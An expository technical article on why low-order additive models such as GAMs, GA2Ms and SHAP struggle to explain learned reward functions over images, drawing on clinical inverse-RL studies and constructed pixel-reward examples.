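# Limits of low-order additive models for explaining objectives learned from images

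## Additive models, interactions and learned objectives

An additive model is a statistical model whose prediction is a sum of terms, each of which depends on one input or a small group of inputs. A reader can plot each term and inspect it alone, so researchers use additive models when people must check a model before relying on it, and also to explain other kinds of models. Learned objectives are worth checking in this way. A learned objective is a scoring function fitted to human demonstrations, comparisons or labels, which engineers may then train another system to maximise.

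Additive explanations work well when the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Images are harder to explain this way because the brightness of one pixel means little without the pixels around it, and much of what a scoring function computes from an image may depend on combinations of too many pixels to plot.

### How a reward is learned, and why people want to read it

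In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour (its policy) to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A programmer can write down the reward for a board game, but nobody knows how to write a good one for driving a car or cleaning a table, so researchers fit a reward function to human data instead.

One kind of data is demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the recorded behaviour of an expert, assumes that it is at least nearly optimal, and looks for a reward function that would make it so. The answer is not unique, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still describes the problem as underspecified, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reaches a single answer only by adding constraints,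 for example by fixing the reward of one reference action in every state.

The other common kind is comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. If R(A) is the total over clip A, the assumed probability that a person prefers A to B is

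P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

and training adjusts the network until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. Only the difference between R(A) and R(B) enters the formula, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. For the Atari video games in the study, the input to the reward function was the last four frames of the screen, which makes it a function of pixels.

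Learned rewards go wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a car in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A system that learns from the driver may reward braking when the light is on, although drivers don't brake because of the light. In Pong, Christiano and colleagues found that a reward fitted only to comparisons from early in training captured only part of the true goal, so some agents avoided losing points but never tried to score, and rallied endlessly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a small example in which the fitted reward equals, up to a constant, the long-run value of being in each state, so it rewards reaching states that are only useful as means to a goal as if they were goals themselves. A policy that is optimal for this fitted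 reward averages −1 on the true reward, although a positive average was possible.

If we check a learned reward by training an agent and watching it, the agent will already be acting on any faults in the reward when we find them. As Michaud and colleagues point out, it is also often unclear whether a trained agent failed because the reward was wrong or because the training was poor. They also expect rewards to be simpler than policies, which is another reason to inspect the reward directly.

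Their paper notes a complication, though. Adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the agent's discount factor, does not change the optimal policy. Since Φ can be arbitrarily complex, two rewards with the same optimal policy may differ greatly in how well a sum of low-order terms describes them. A failed additive explanation is therefore evidence about the fitted function, and not necessarily about the complexity of the goal.

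### Sums that a person can draw

A generalised additive model (GAM) has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here y is the outcome, E[y] its expected value, x₁ to xₚ are the features, and β₀ is a constant. The link function g is a fixed transformation that puts the outcome on a scale where adding makes sense; for a probability the usual choice is the logarithm of the odds. Each fⱼ is a shape function, which one can plot as a curve. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added terms for selected pairs of features and named the result GA2M:

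g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A pair term is a surface rather than a curve, but it still fits on paper as a heatmap.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features each, to predict who would die. The shape function for age is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and reaches about 0.35 at 85 and above. If the scale is log-odds, that difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8, before counting any pair terms that involve age. Another term lowered the predicted risk for people with asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, but using this term to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous. A doctor can see the faulty term and delete or redraw it. The readable model was again at least as accurate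 as a much less readable method. It ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest.

People would like to do this with a reward function, and *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) used a GAM to recover clinicians' goals.

The curves can come from splines, decision trees or neural networks. *Neural Additive Models*, by Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, introduced the neural version, in which each feature gets its own small network, the outputs are summed, and all the networks train together. Plots of the curves then describe the model's computation exactly. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the model scored 0.830 (higher is better), almost the same as the 0.832 for an unrestricted network. In predicting Californian house prices, its typical error was 14% larger than the unrestricted network's.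 A plausible reason is that longitude or latitude alone gives little information about a neighbourhood.

Even a correct curve needs careful interpretation. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that when one feature is nearly a function of the others, effects can shift from one curve to another with almost no change in the model's predictions. If two features are identical, the choice of which one to attribute an effect to is arbitrary. Images are prone to this problem because neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical.

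### Interactions, and three ways to account for them

The interaction order of a term is the number of features it depends on jointly, meaning that its effect can't be written as a sum of functions of fewer of those features. In an example from Lou and colleagues, log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃, the only interaction is x₂x₃, which has order two. The logarithm is not an interaction, although it combines x₁ and x₃ in one expression, because it equals 2 log x₁ + log x₃.

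Whether an objective adds its conditions or multiplies them affects how well an additive model can explain it. Let a be 1 if a robot has cleaned the table and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if it has broken nothing and 0 otherwise. Cleaning always adds one point under the reward a + b, but under a × b it adds a point only if nothing is broken. A single curve for a can't show this dependence on b, and can at best show an average over the cases in the data. A low-order additive model, which has only one- and two-variable terms, could still represent a × b with one heatmap, but it couldn't represent a product of five conditions, even with a heatmap for every pair.

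Functional ANOVA makes this bookkeeping exact. It writes any function F of n features as

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₙ(x₁, …, xₙ),

a constant, then single-feature effects, then pair effects, and so on up to a term that involves everything. Without further rules the split is not unique. For any numbers α and β, the product x₁x₂ equals −αβ + βx₁ + αx₂ + (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β), so one can make the single-feature effects as large or as small as one pleases. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, use the standard repair: every term must average to zero over each of its own features, so that an interaction keeps only the variance that no smaller set of features explains. For independent features this sets α and β to the two means. If both means are zero, the single-feature effects of the product vanish altogether, and a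 product of ten such features likewise has all its variance at order ten. The split depends on the data distribution as well as on the function. When features depend on one another one needs a generalised version with weaker conditions, which *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) sets out.

The Shapley value has a narrower scope, since it explains one prediction at a time. In game theory, it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a prediction, one reveals the features in random order, records how much the expected output changes as each is revealed, and averages over all orders. SHAP is the usual software form. With independent features, the share of feature i is the sum of the ANOVA terms f_S(x)/|S| over every group S that contains i, where |S| is the group's size, so every interaction is split equally among its members. For a GAM, the shares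 are the heights of the curves, up to a constant, and Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, therefore treat SHAP and the GAM as two sides of one idea. But the shares can't distinguish an interaction from an additive function at a single point. If both features have mean zero, the product x₁x₂ equals 6 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, and each feature gets 3. The function 1.5x₁ + x₂ gives the same shares at that point. The shares always add up to the prediction minus its average, whether or not the function has any additive structure, but this sum is easily mistaken for evidence of such structure.

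A saliency map marks how strongly each pixel of one image affects the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one pixel changes slightly. An occlusion map blurs one region after another and records how much the output changes. Michaud and colleagues recommend occlusion maps for large images, where the output usually depends on blocks of pixels. Both kinds of map describe sensitivity near one input. For the function x₁x₂, the gradient at (2, 3) is 3 for the first feature and 2 for the second. At (0, 0) it is zero for both, even though the function depends on both. Researchers disagree about how useful saliency maps are, even for describing this local sensitivity. Michaud and colleagues found that gradient maps were often sensible and passed basic checks, whereas Enouen and Liu cite tests in which most saliency methods revealed little beyond the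 edges in the picture.

### What changes with images

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixel positions, which form about 1.26 billion pairs and about 21 trillion triples. These counts ignore colour, which triples the number of inputs. The pneumonia model had 1,035 possible pairs and used ten. Lou and colleagues aimed their method at problems with up to thousands of features and called the search for pairs almost intractable with millions of features. A photograph falls between the two. Even if every term could be computed correctly, the number of terms would still be an obstacle. At one per second, a person would need 14 hours to look at the curves for single pixels and about 40 years to look at the heatmaps for pairs.

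A shorter list would not help much if nobody could say what its entries meant. "Age 85" means the same thing in every patient record, but a brightness of 200 at row 90, column 140 may belong to a wing in one photograph and to the sky in the next. Even a slight camera movement can change what the pixel shows. A shape function for that pixel can therefore describe the model exactly and still give a reader nothing to agree or disagree with. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if their features are.

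Low-order terms cannot represent some kinds of structure. One example is a reward of 1 whenever a small cross of five bright pixels appears anywhere in the picture. Recognising the cross at a given place requires all five pixels together, and because the cross can appear anywhere, the reward depends jointly on all the places. Curves and heatmaps can show that brightness in certain spots makes a cross somewhat more likely, but they cannot represent the rule itself, even with more computing power or more patient readers.

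These difficulties often occur together, but solving one may not solve the others. Michaud and colleagues studied a gridworld, shown as an 11 by 11 pixel image, in which an agent earns a reward when it covers a goal block. The true rule checks whether the agent now stands where there was a goal in the earlier frame. If each block fills one pixel, a GA2M can in principle represent this rule exactly, using one pair term for each of the 121 positions, out of 29,161 possible pairs. Pixels also have a fixed meaning in this gridworld, because a given shade always stands for the same object. If the goal were a shape instead of a single pixel, pairs would no longer suffice. Conversely, replacing pixels with properties that a person can name, such as wing colour, can give a short list of meaningful features, but the objective may still depend on five of them at once.

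Most measurements of how much accuracy additive models lose on images come from image classifiers rather than learned rewards. Michaud and colleagues believed in 2020 that they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. The survey of earlier work in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) is still short: rewards in the form of decision trees or logical rules, a few attempts to simplify a deep reward or imitate it with a tree, some tests of explanations for linear rewards, and the saliency maps just described. A classifier's score and a learned reward are both numbers computed from pixels, so the arguments about counting and structure apply to both. The error figures probably transfer less well, because researchers usually test a classifier on photographs much like those it trained on, while an agent that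 maximises a reward may steer towards unusual inputs, where a simplified copy of the reward is least likely to be accurate.

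## Clinicians' goals in intensive care: a reward that a GAM can show

Intensive care staff take dozens of measurements of each patient, each with a name, a unit and usually a normal range. In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chun-Hao Chang, George Adam, Rich Caruana and Anna Goldenberg used records of these measurements to recover the reward behind doctors' treatment decisions, and they represented that reward as a GAM. They say they were the first to use a GAM for this purpose.

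The aim was to learn doctors' goals rather than their rules for treatment. A model that copies doctors can show that they give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, when the pressure is low. It doesn't show what pressure the doctors are aiming for. Knowing the goal is useful because one such as "keep it above 65" would still apply in a hospital with different treatments.

### How the method works

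Chang and colleagues assume that doctors choose a treatment for its expected result, so their reward depends on the patient's next state instead of the current one. The records only contain the result of the treatment each patient received, so they first train a model to predict the next state under any treatment. Sicker patients tend to get more aggressive treatment and also tend to do worse, so a naive model could make the treatment look harmful. To correct for this, they use a neural network to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, given the patient's history. When training the prediction model, they weight each record by the treatment's overall frequency divided by that probability, so that unusual choices count for more. The correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

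The second step uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains two models against each other. A policy proposes treatments, and the prediction model supplies the resulting states. A classifier called the discriminator tries to tell these generated steps from the recorded ones. When treatment a takes a patient from state s to state s′, the discriminator's log-odds that a doctor chose the treatment are

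D = g(s′) + h(s′) − h(s) − log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a. If doctors often choose a treatment that the policy rarely chooses, training raises the reward for the states to which it leads. The policy is trained to collect that reward, so it begins to choose the treatment more often. Ideally this continues until the discriminator can't tell the two kinds of step apart. The function h is there to absorb differences of the form Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), which do not affect the optimal policy, and g is left to represent the reward itself.

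In ordinary AIRL, g is a neural network that can combine its inputs in any way. Chang and colleagues made both g and h GAMs, so the last step is to plot the curves of g, one for each measurement. AIRL comes with a theoretical argument that g matches the true reward up to a constant. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that, for the GAM version, this argument also requires the doctors' true reward to be a GAM of the next state. The method therefore assumes that the goal is additive and cannot be used to test whether it is.

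Many earlier methods assumed that the reward was linear, which is more restrictive than a GAM. For example, doctors want a patient's temperature to stay between about 36 and 38 degrees. A linear reward can't represent this goal, because its value at 37 degrees is exactly halfway between its values at 35 and 39, so it can't be higher than both. It can only favour higher temperatures, favour lower ones, or ignore temperature. A GAM can represent the goal without interactions, using a single curve that peaks in the middle.

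### A simulation with a known reward

Nobody knows the true reward of a real doctor, so Chang and colleagues first tested the method on a simple simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated patient has four vital signs, each with between two and five levels, and may have diabetes. There are three treatments, each on or off, and 1,440 possible states in all. The true reward was the sum of one value per vital sign. Glucose, for example, contributed 0 at the middle of its five levels, −0.4 one level away and −0.8 two levels away. They computed the optimal policy for this reward, used it to generate 5,000 patient histories, and tried to recover the reward from them. They then repeated the test with a linear true reward.

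The table gives the main results for a discount factor of 0.9. The score is the total true reward that the resulting policy collected, and the curve error is the distance between the recovered and true curves.

| Form of the recovered reward | Score, additive truth | Curve error, additive truth | Score, linear truth | Curve error, linear truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −6.449 | 0.471 | 1.698 | 0.016 |
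| GAM | −0.894 | 0.282 | 1.682 | 0.073 |
| Fully connected network | −0.947 | – | 1.687 | – |
| Simulated expert | −0.883 | 0 | 1.708 | 0 |

When the true reward was additive but not linear, the linear version failed badly, and its curves were nearly flat. The GAM almost matched the expert. It also did slightly better than the fully connected network, which could have represented the same sums, so restricting the model to sums seems to have helped a little when the true reward was additive.

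The additive form was correct in every test, however, because both true rewards were sums of single-feature terms. The study did not test it on a reward with an interaction between features, such as one that penalised a fast heart rate only when blood pressure was low. The simulation was also favourable because the researchers used the simulator itself as the prediction model, which made the predictions perfect, and because the reward had only four meaningful inputs, to which they added one of pure noise.

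The results also show that a good policy is weak evidence of a correct reward. The GAM's policy came within 0.011 of the expert's score, but its curve error was still more than half the linear version's. When the true reward was linear and the discount factor was 0.5, the linear version scored 0.343 against the expert's 0.345, even though its slope for glucose had the wrong sign.

### Low blood pressure in real patients

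The second test used 9,404 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. The task was to manage low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, each given at one of four levels. The GAM had 29 curves, one for each measurement that changes over time.

Many of the curves looked medically sensible. The reward rose as mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, climbed above 65, and fell after 100. Clinicians who had designed a reward by hand for an earlier study had chosen the same range. The reward dropped once lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen, went above 2. It was higher for temperatures between 36 and 38 degrees, and fell sharply when the patient's air supply was more than 50 percent oxygen. The linear version got the direction wrong for lactate, potassium and the patient's level of consciousness. It even assigned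 a higher reward to lower systolic pressure, the peak pressure in each heartbeat, in patients whose doctors were trying to raise it. Chang and colleagues suspect that a linear model compensates for its poor fit on one feature by reversing the slopes of correlated ones.

The GAM's curves also wrongly assigned a high reward to a systolic pressure of around 200, a heart rate of 20 and dangerously low blood oxygen. The researchers attribute at least the first error to the decision trees inside their GAM, which tend to leave a curve flat at the extremes. Correlated features may also contribute. The model included systolic, diastolic and mean pressure, and the mean is roughly a weighted average of the other two, so the curve for mean pressure may include the penalty for very high pressure. Someone reading only the systolic curve would then be misled, which is the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues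 described. A doctor can at least see that the curve is wrong, which would be much harder with a neural network.

Agreement with medical guidelines makes the curves plausible, but it doesn't prove that they describe the doctors' goals. For example, the curve for bilirubin drops at 1.2, the upper limit for a healthy liver, but it is not obvious that doctors give fluids or vasopressors to keep bilirubin below it.

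Action matching, the share of recorded decisions in which the policy picks the same treatment as the doctor, doesn't establish whether a recovered reward reflects clinicians' goals. Chang and colleagues report 74.7% for the GAM version, 74.8% for the linear version and 74.4% for the network. Plain imitation, which copies decisions without recovering any reward, reached 72.0%. When they removed the part of training that initially keeps the policy close to imitation, the GAM version fell to 12.9%. Much of the agreement with doctors therefore depends on imitation, whatever the quality of the reward. The linear version's policy prescribed fluids but no vasopressors, yet it matched about as many decisions as the GAM's, which used both but at higher doses than the doctors did.

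The network's 74.4% is only weak evidence that interactions don't matter here. The network could have represented any interaction and still scored no better, but the same measure couldn't separate the GAM from a linear reward with several slopes reversed, so it would probably not detect a missing interaction either.

Missing information may be a bigger problem than missing interactions. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B for the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard method will infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. On hypotension records from a newer version of the same database, a standard method with a neural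 network as its reward matched 63.2% of decisions. The researchers then looked for the smallest patient-specific adjustments to the reward that would make the doctors' decisions look nearly optimal. With these adjustments, the figure rose to 89.4%. They fitted the adjustments to the decisions being explained, so the rise is not a gain in predictive accuracy. But the original reward could already use any interaction among the recorded features, so its shortfall can't be due to an additive form. If clinicians were relying on something they saw at the bedside and did not record, a GAM's curves would be misleading too.

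### A tree with every interaction, over five features

An earlier paper, *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* by Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, made the opposite compromise. Interviews with intensive care doctors showed that they tend to think in categories, such as an acceptable or a worrying blood pressure, so the paper combined AIRL with a type of decision tree. The model divides each feature into three ranges, learns the boundaries, and gives every combination of ranges its own reward. Other researchers have also tried this form of reward on images.

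With five features there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so this reward can represent an interaction among all five. But the number of combinations triples with each added feature, so the 29 measurements in the GAM study would produce about 69 trillion.

The tree version matched 64.4% of doctors' decisions, compared with 71.1% for a neural network reward. Chang and colleagues cite this gap as an advantage of GAMs, which roughly equalled a neural network in their own study. But the gap is hard to interpret because the tree used only five features and divided each into three coarse ranges. The two studies' percentages also can't be compared, because Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez distinguished 25 treatment combinations rather than 16 and used half-hour steps instead of two-hour ones.

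The training method pushed unimportant rewards towards zero, which left about 73 of the 243 to interpret. An intensive care doctor who examined them found that the highest and lowest made sense. He was less convinced by those in between, some of which gave more weight to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, than to blood pressure. The order of these intermediate rewards also changed between training runs, while the highest and lowest rewards stayed much the same. Intermediate rewards often belong to patients who are doing well on some measurements and badly on others, and interactions between goals would matter most for these patients.

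Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also tried to simplify the neural network's reward after training by fitting an ordinary decision tree with up to 243 leaves to it. The fit was very poor, with a typical error of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet a reward trained as a tree from the start led to policies not much worse than those from the neural network's reward. Since many different rewards can produce the same behaviour, it may be possible to learn a simple reward directly even when a complex one trained on the same decisions can't be simplified.

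### Later rewards built from named features

More recent clinical rewards vary in how readable they are. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, used a language model to design rewards for three intensive care tasks, without trying to recover what doctors want. The core of each reward is a weighted sum over selected measurements. Each measurement gets a score for how healthy its value is, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the measurement gets older, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is a poor guide to the patient's condition now. One heatmap per measurement would show this interaction between value and age. Another factor, which depends on time, multiplies the whole sum. That makes every term a three-way interaction, but a reader can plot the shared factor once, separately from the rest. A reward with high-order interactions can therefore still be readable if its formula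 has a simple structure.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, had a language model grade how well each patient's stay had gone from the hospital's discharge summary. They then fitted a reward to comparisons between patients. The reward is a neural network, so it has no curves to plot even though its inputs include 48 named variables. One of these is the shock index, heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. A GAM given the shock index as a feature could represent the joint effect of the two measurements with one curve, but a GAM given only the original measurements could not represent the ratio. Additive models may work well in medicine partly because doctors have already identified and named useful combinations like this one, while no such list comes with pixels.

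Research on simulated robots shows the interactions in a learned reward more clearly. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) start from a large set of candidate terms, each a product of up to three state variables such as speeds and joint angles. They keep the terms that best predict how probable an expert's trajectories are, then learn a weight for each. For HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot with 17 state variables, the final reward has 12 terms. Two terms depend on one variable, eight on two variables and two on three variables. A GAM could therefore represent only two of the terms exactly, and a GA2M could represent ten.

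The robot's true reward is simpler than this. It is a term for forward movement minus a penalty for high torque, the turning force at the joints. But the learner did not have access to the robot's position or the torques, and had to reconstruct the reward from related variables. At least some of the interactions may therefore come from the available features rather than from the goal. The same could happen with images, where a goal that is a simple sum over objects may become a complicated function of pixels.

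The learned formula was still useful. A policy trained on it collected 5,514 points of true reward, compared with 4,923 for a policy trained on a reward linear in the state variables and 6,806 for the expert. The formula could also be edited. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled the weight on forward speed and retrained the robot, its average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved the weight, it fell to 0.09, although speeds varied widely within each case.

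In the GAM study, Chang and colleagues warn that GAMs and GA2Ms may not work well where higher-order interactions are important. They give images as an example but did not test any. In the robot study, Baimukashev and colleagues also list images as a limitation, and suggest first compressing each image into a short list of numbers with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct its input from such a list. That would make the search for terms manageable, but someone would still have to work out what each number meant before the formula could explain anything.

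## A constructed reward on pixels: how much one- and two-pixel terms can hold

Nobody could check whether the doctors' goals in the intensive care study were additive, because nobody knew the true reward. A constructed reward has a known formula, so one can calculate exactly how much of it a low-order additive model could capture. Such toy rewards show which kinds of goal curves and heatmaps can represent, and how easily a small change in the task can produce a goal they can't, but they don't establish what a network learns from photographs.

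### The ceiling on a low-order model

The calculation relies on the rule of the functional ANOVA that every term averages to zero over each of its own features. Suppose the features are independent. Take the terms f₁(x₁) and f₁₂(x₁, x₂), and average their product over x₂ while holding x₁ fixed. The first factor doesn't change and the second averages to zero, so the product averages to zero too. The same argument works for any two different terms, because at least one feature belongs to only one of them. The cross products therefore vanish from the variance of the whole function, which leaves

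Var(F) = Σ V_S,

where V_S is the variance of the term for the group of features S. The share of order k is the sum of V_S over all groups of size k, divided by Var(F).

Now let G be any additive model with terms g_S of order k or lower. Its average squared error is

Σ E[(f_S − g_S)²] over groups of up to k features, plus Σ V_S over larger groups.

Copying every low-order term of F into G reduces the first sum to zero, but no choice of G changes the second sum. The best order-k model therefore explains exactly the shares up to order k, and more data or longer training cannot increase that amount. *Mean dimension of radial basis functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2023) gives the result for k = 1, where the closest additive function in mean square is the constant plus the single-feature effects.

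Take the robot that earns a point only if it has cleaned the table (a = 1) and broken nothing (b = 1). If each is true half the time, independently, the reward is

a × b = 0.25 + 0.5(a − 0.5) + 0.5(b − 0.5) + (a − 0.5)(b − 0.5).

The last three terms each have a variance of 1/16, so a GAM explains two thirds of the variance and one heatmap explains the rest. Lengerich and colleagues point out that "a or b" has the same two single-feature effects, and the same interaction with its sign reversed. The best GAM for a robot that must meet both conditions would therefore have the same curves as the best GAM for a robot that needs to meet only one, with a different constant.

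### A goal that moves

The constructed task uses a 10 by 10 grid, shown as a picture with two colour channels. One red pixel marks the agent's cell and one green pixel marks the goal's. The two positions are independent and uniformly random. The reward is 1 when the agent and goal share a cell and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.01.

The 200 pixel values are not independent, since exactly one red pixel is on at any time. But a sum of single-pixel terms is a function of the agent's position plus a function of the goal's position, and the two positions are independent. The average reward is 0.01 whichever cell the agent is in, and the same holds for the goal. All the curves are therefore flat, and single-pixel terms explain none of the variance. Pair terms explain all of it, because the reward is the sum of 100 terms, one per cell, each equal to 1 when that cell's red and green pixels are both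 on and 0 otherwise. The gridworld that Michaud and colleagues studied has the same structure, with an earlier frame in place of the green channel.

The single-pixel effects vanish because the goal moves. If it never moved, one red pixel would determine the reward. Suppose the goal is in its usual cell 90% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other 99. Single-pixel terms then explain 81% of the variance, and the curves show a large reward for standing in the usual cell and almost none elsewhere. A reader would probably conclude that the designers wanted the agent in that cell, which is wrong whenever the goal is somewhere else.

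Now add a door to the original task. One more pixel shows whether it is open, which it is half the time, independently of everything else, and the agent gets the reward only if it is. Writing M for the old reward and D for the door (1 if open), the new reward splits into

M × D = 0.005 + 0.01(D − 0.5) + 0.5(M − 0.01) + (M − 0.01)(D − 0.5).

The door alone accounts for 0.5% of the variance. The term for the two positions accounts for 49.75%, and the term for both positions and the door accounts for the other 49.75%. A GA2M can therefore explain at most about half of the variance. When the agent is at the goal, the best GA2M predicts a reward of 0.505 if the door is open and 0.495 if it is shut. The true rewards are 1 and 0. Someone who inspected the model's terms could easily conclude that the door hardly matters. With a second door of the same kind, a GA2M can explain at most about 26% of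 the variance.

### Shapes that can appear anywhere

Single dots are an easy case, because real objects have shapes. In another constructed example, each picture contains one chevron of three lit pixels, either ">" or "<" with equal probability, at a random position on the 10 by 10 grid. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so every position is equally likely. The reward is 1 if the chevron points right and 0 if it points left.

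Each pixel is on in 3% of pictures whichever way the chevron points, so no single pixel carries any information about the reward. Pairs don't help either. Left- and right-pointing chevrons both contain one pair of pixels in the same column with a gap between them, and one pair of neighbours along each diagonal. Since the position is random, any two pixels in the grid light up together equally often in both cases. No function of two pixels therefore correlates with the reward, and neither does any sum of such functions, whether or not the pixels are independent. A GA2M explains none of the variation in the reward, even though a person can see at a glance which way the chevron points. Third-order terms suffice, one for each of the 100 places where a right-pointing chevron could be.

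In general, an object that can appear anywhere spreads its effect thinly over every pixel it might light, and other objects light the same pixels at other times. Averaging over positions then removes the differences between objects. On a grid with real edges, the cancellation would be slightly imperfect because some pixels near the border would be associated more with one direction. Fitting a GAM to such data could produce an effect at those pixels that has little to do with chevrons.

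An additive model can fit a reward well even when the reward depends on many pixels. Suppose the reward measures how close a picture is to a fixed target. If the reward is minus the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixels, it is exactly additive. If it is instead minus the ordinary distance, which is the square root of that sum, Hoyt and Owen show that it gets ever closer to additive as the number of inputs grows, under mild conditions on independent inputs. The share that a GAM misses shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of inputs.

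A reward like this is readable because it compares each pixel with the target pixel in the same position, but this also often makes it a poor goal. Suppose the target shows a bright cup on a black table. Removing the cup changes only the pixels it covered. Moving it aside by more than its own width changes those pixels and an equal number of new ones, so the squared difference is twice as large. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore prefer no cup to a cup slightly out of place.

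### A detector that needs every pixel

The next constructed objective has a fixed position but needs many pixels at once. Let it equal 1 when m particular pixels are all on, and 0 otherwise. Each pixel is on with probability p, independently. The detector is the product x₁x₂…xₘ, and one can write each factor as p + (xᵢ − p) and multiply out. Each group S of pixels then gets the term

p^(m−|S|) × the product of (xᵢ − p) over the pixels in S.

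Every such term averages to zero over each of its own pixels, so this is already the functional ANOVA. *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions* (2025) uses the same building blocks, with each (xᵢ − p) divided by its standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so that the squared coefficients can be added up directly. Collecting the variances by group size gives

share of order j = C(m, j) p^(m−j) (1 − p)^j / (1 − p^m),

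where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j pixels from m. This happens to be the probability that exactly j pixels are off, given that at least one is. So a GA2M does well when most pictures that fail the test fail it by one or two pixels, and badly when most fail by more.

The table gives the combined share of orders one and two, which is the most that a GA2M can explain.

| Pixels required | On 10% of the time | On 50% of the time | On 90% of the time |
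|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 48% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 5.4% | 89% |

Across each row, the formula for the objective stays the same, but changing the pictures changes the order needed for a near-perfect fit. *Learning multivariate functions with low-dimensional structures using polynomial bases* (2019) defines the superposition dimension of a function as the smallest order at which terms up to that order explain a chosen share of the variance. At the 99% threshold used in *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025), the ten-pixel detector has dimension nine when pixels are on half the time and four when they are on 90% of the time.

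An explanation can therefore pass a fidelity test on one set of pictures and be useless on another. The best GA2M for ten pixels that are on 90% of the time, the one that explains 89%, has a typical error of 0.16 on those pictures. If the pixels are on only half the time, the same model's typical error is 2.7, although the objective is always 0 or 1. The model outputs 0.93 with all ten pixels on, close to the correct 1, but 1.36 with five off and 12.6 with all ten off. These errors come from the heatmaps, which fit a curved surface to pictures with few dark pixels. That surface keeps rising when it should stay flat, so an agent that searched for the highest value of this approximation would switch every pixel off.

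### Three signs, and equal thirds

Low-order terms can always explain some of the detector, though sometimes very little, but they can explain none of the reward in a constructed sorting task. A robot drops blocks into two bins. When a lamp is on, red blocks belong on the left and blue blocks on the right, and when the lamp is off, the rule reverses. Let s₁ be +1 for a red block and −1 for a blue one, s₂ be +1 for the left bin and −1 for the right, and s₃ be +1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off. The reward is +1 for a correct drop and −1 for a wrong one, so it equals s₁s₂s₃.

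If the three signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the average reward is zero even when any two of them are known. The best GA2M is therefore the constant 0, with flat curves and blank heatmaps, and the third-order term accounts for all the variance. This reward is one of the products of signs that *Boolean Functions with Biased Inputs* (2019) treats as the basic units for building every other function of fair binary inputs.

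SHAP divides each interaction equally among its members, so colour, bin and lamp each get +1/3 of the reward after a correct drop and −1/3 after a wrong one. When all three signs are positive, the additive function (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3 gives the same shares, so the shares alone don't show which function SHAP is explaining. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that this ambiguity is general. SHAP can settle every question about which function in a class it is explaining only if no function in the class has interactions. They also prove that an extension of SHAP that gives shares to groups of up to k features fails in the same way once there are interactions among k + 1 or more. An extension to pairs would therefore still be inadequate for the sorting robot, whose reward depends on a three-way interaction.

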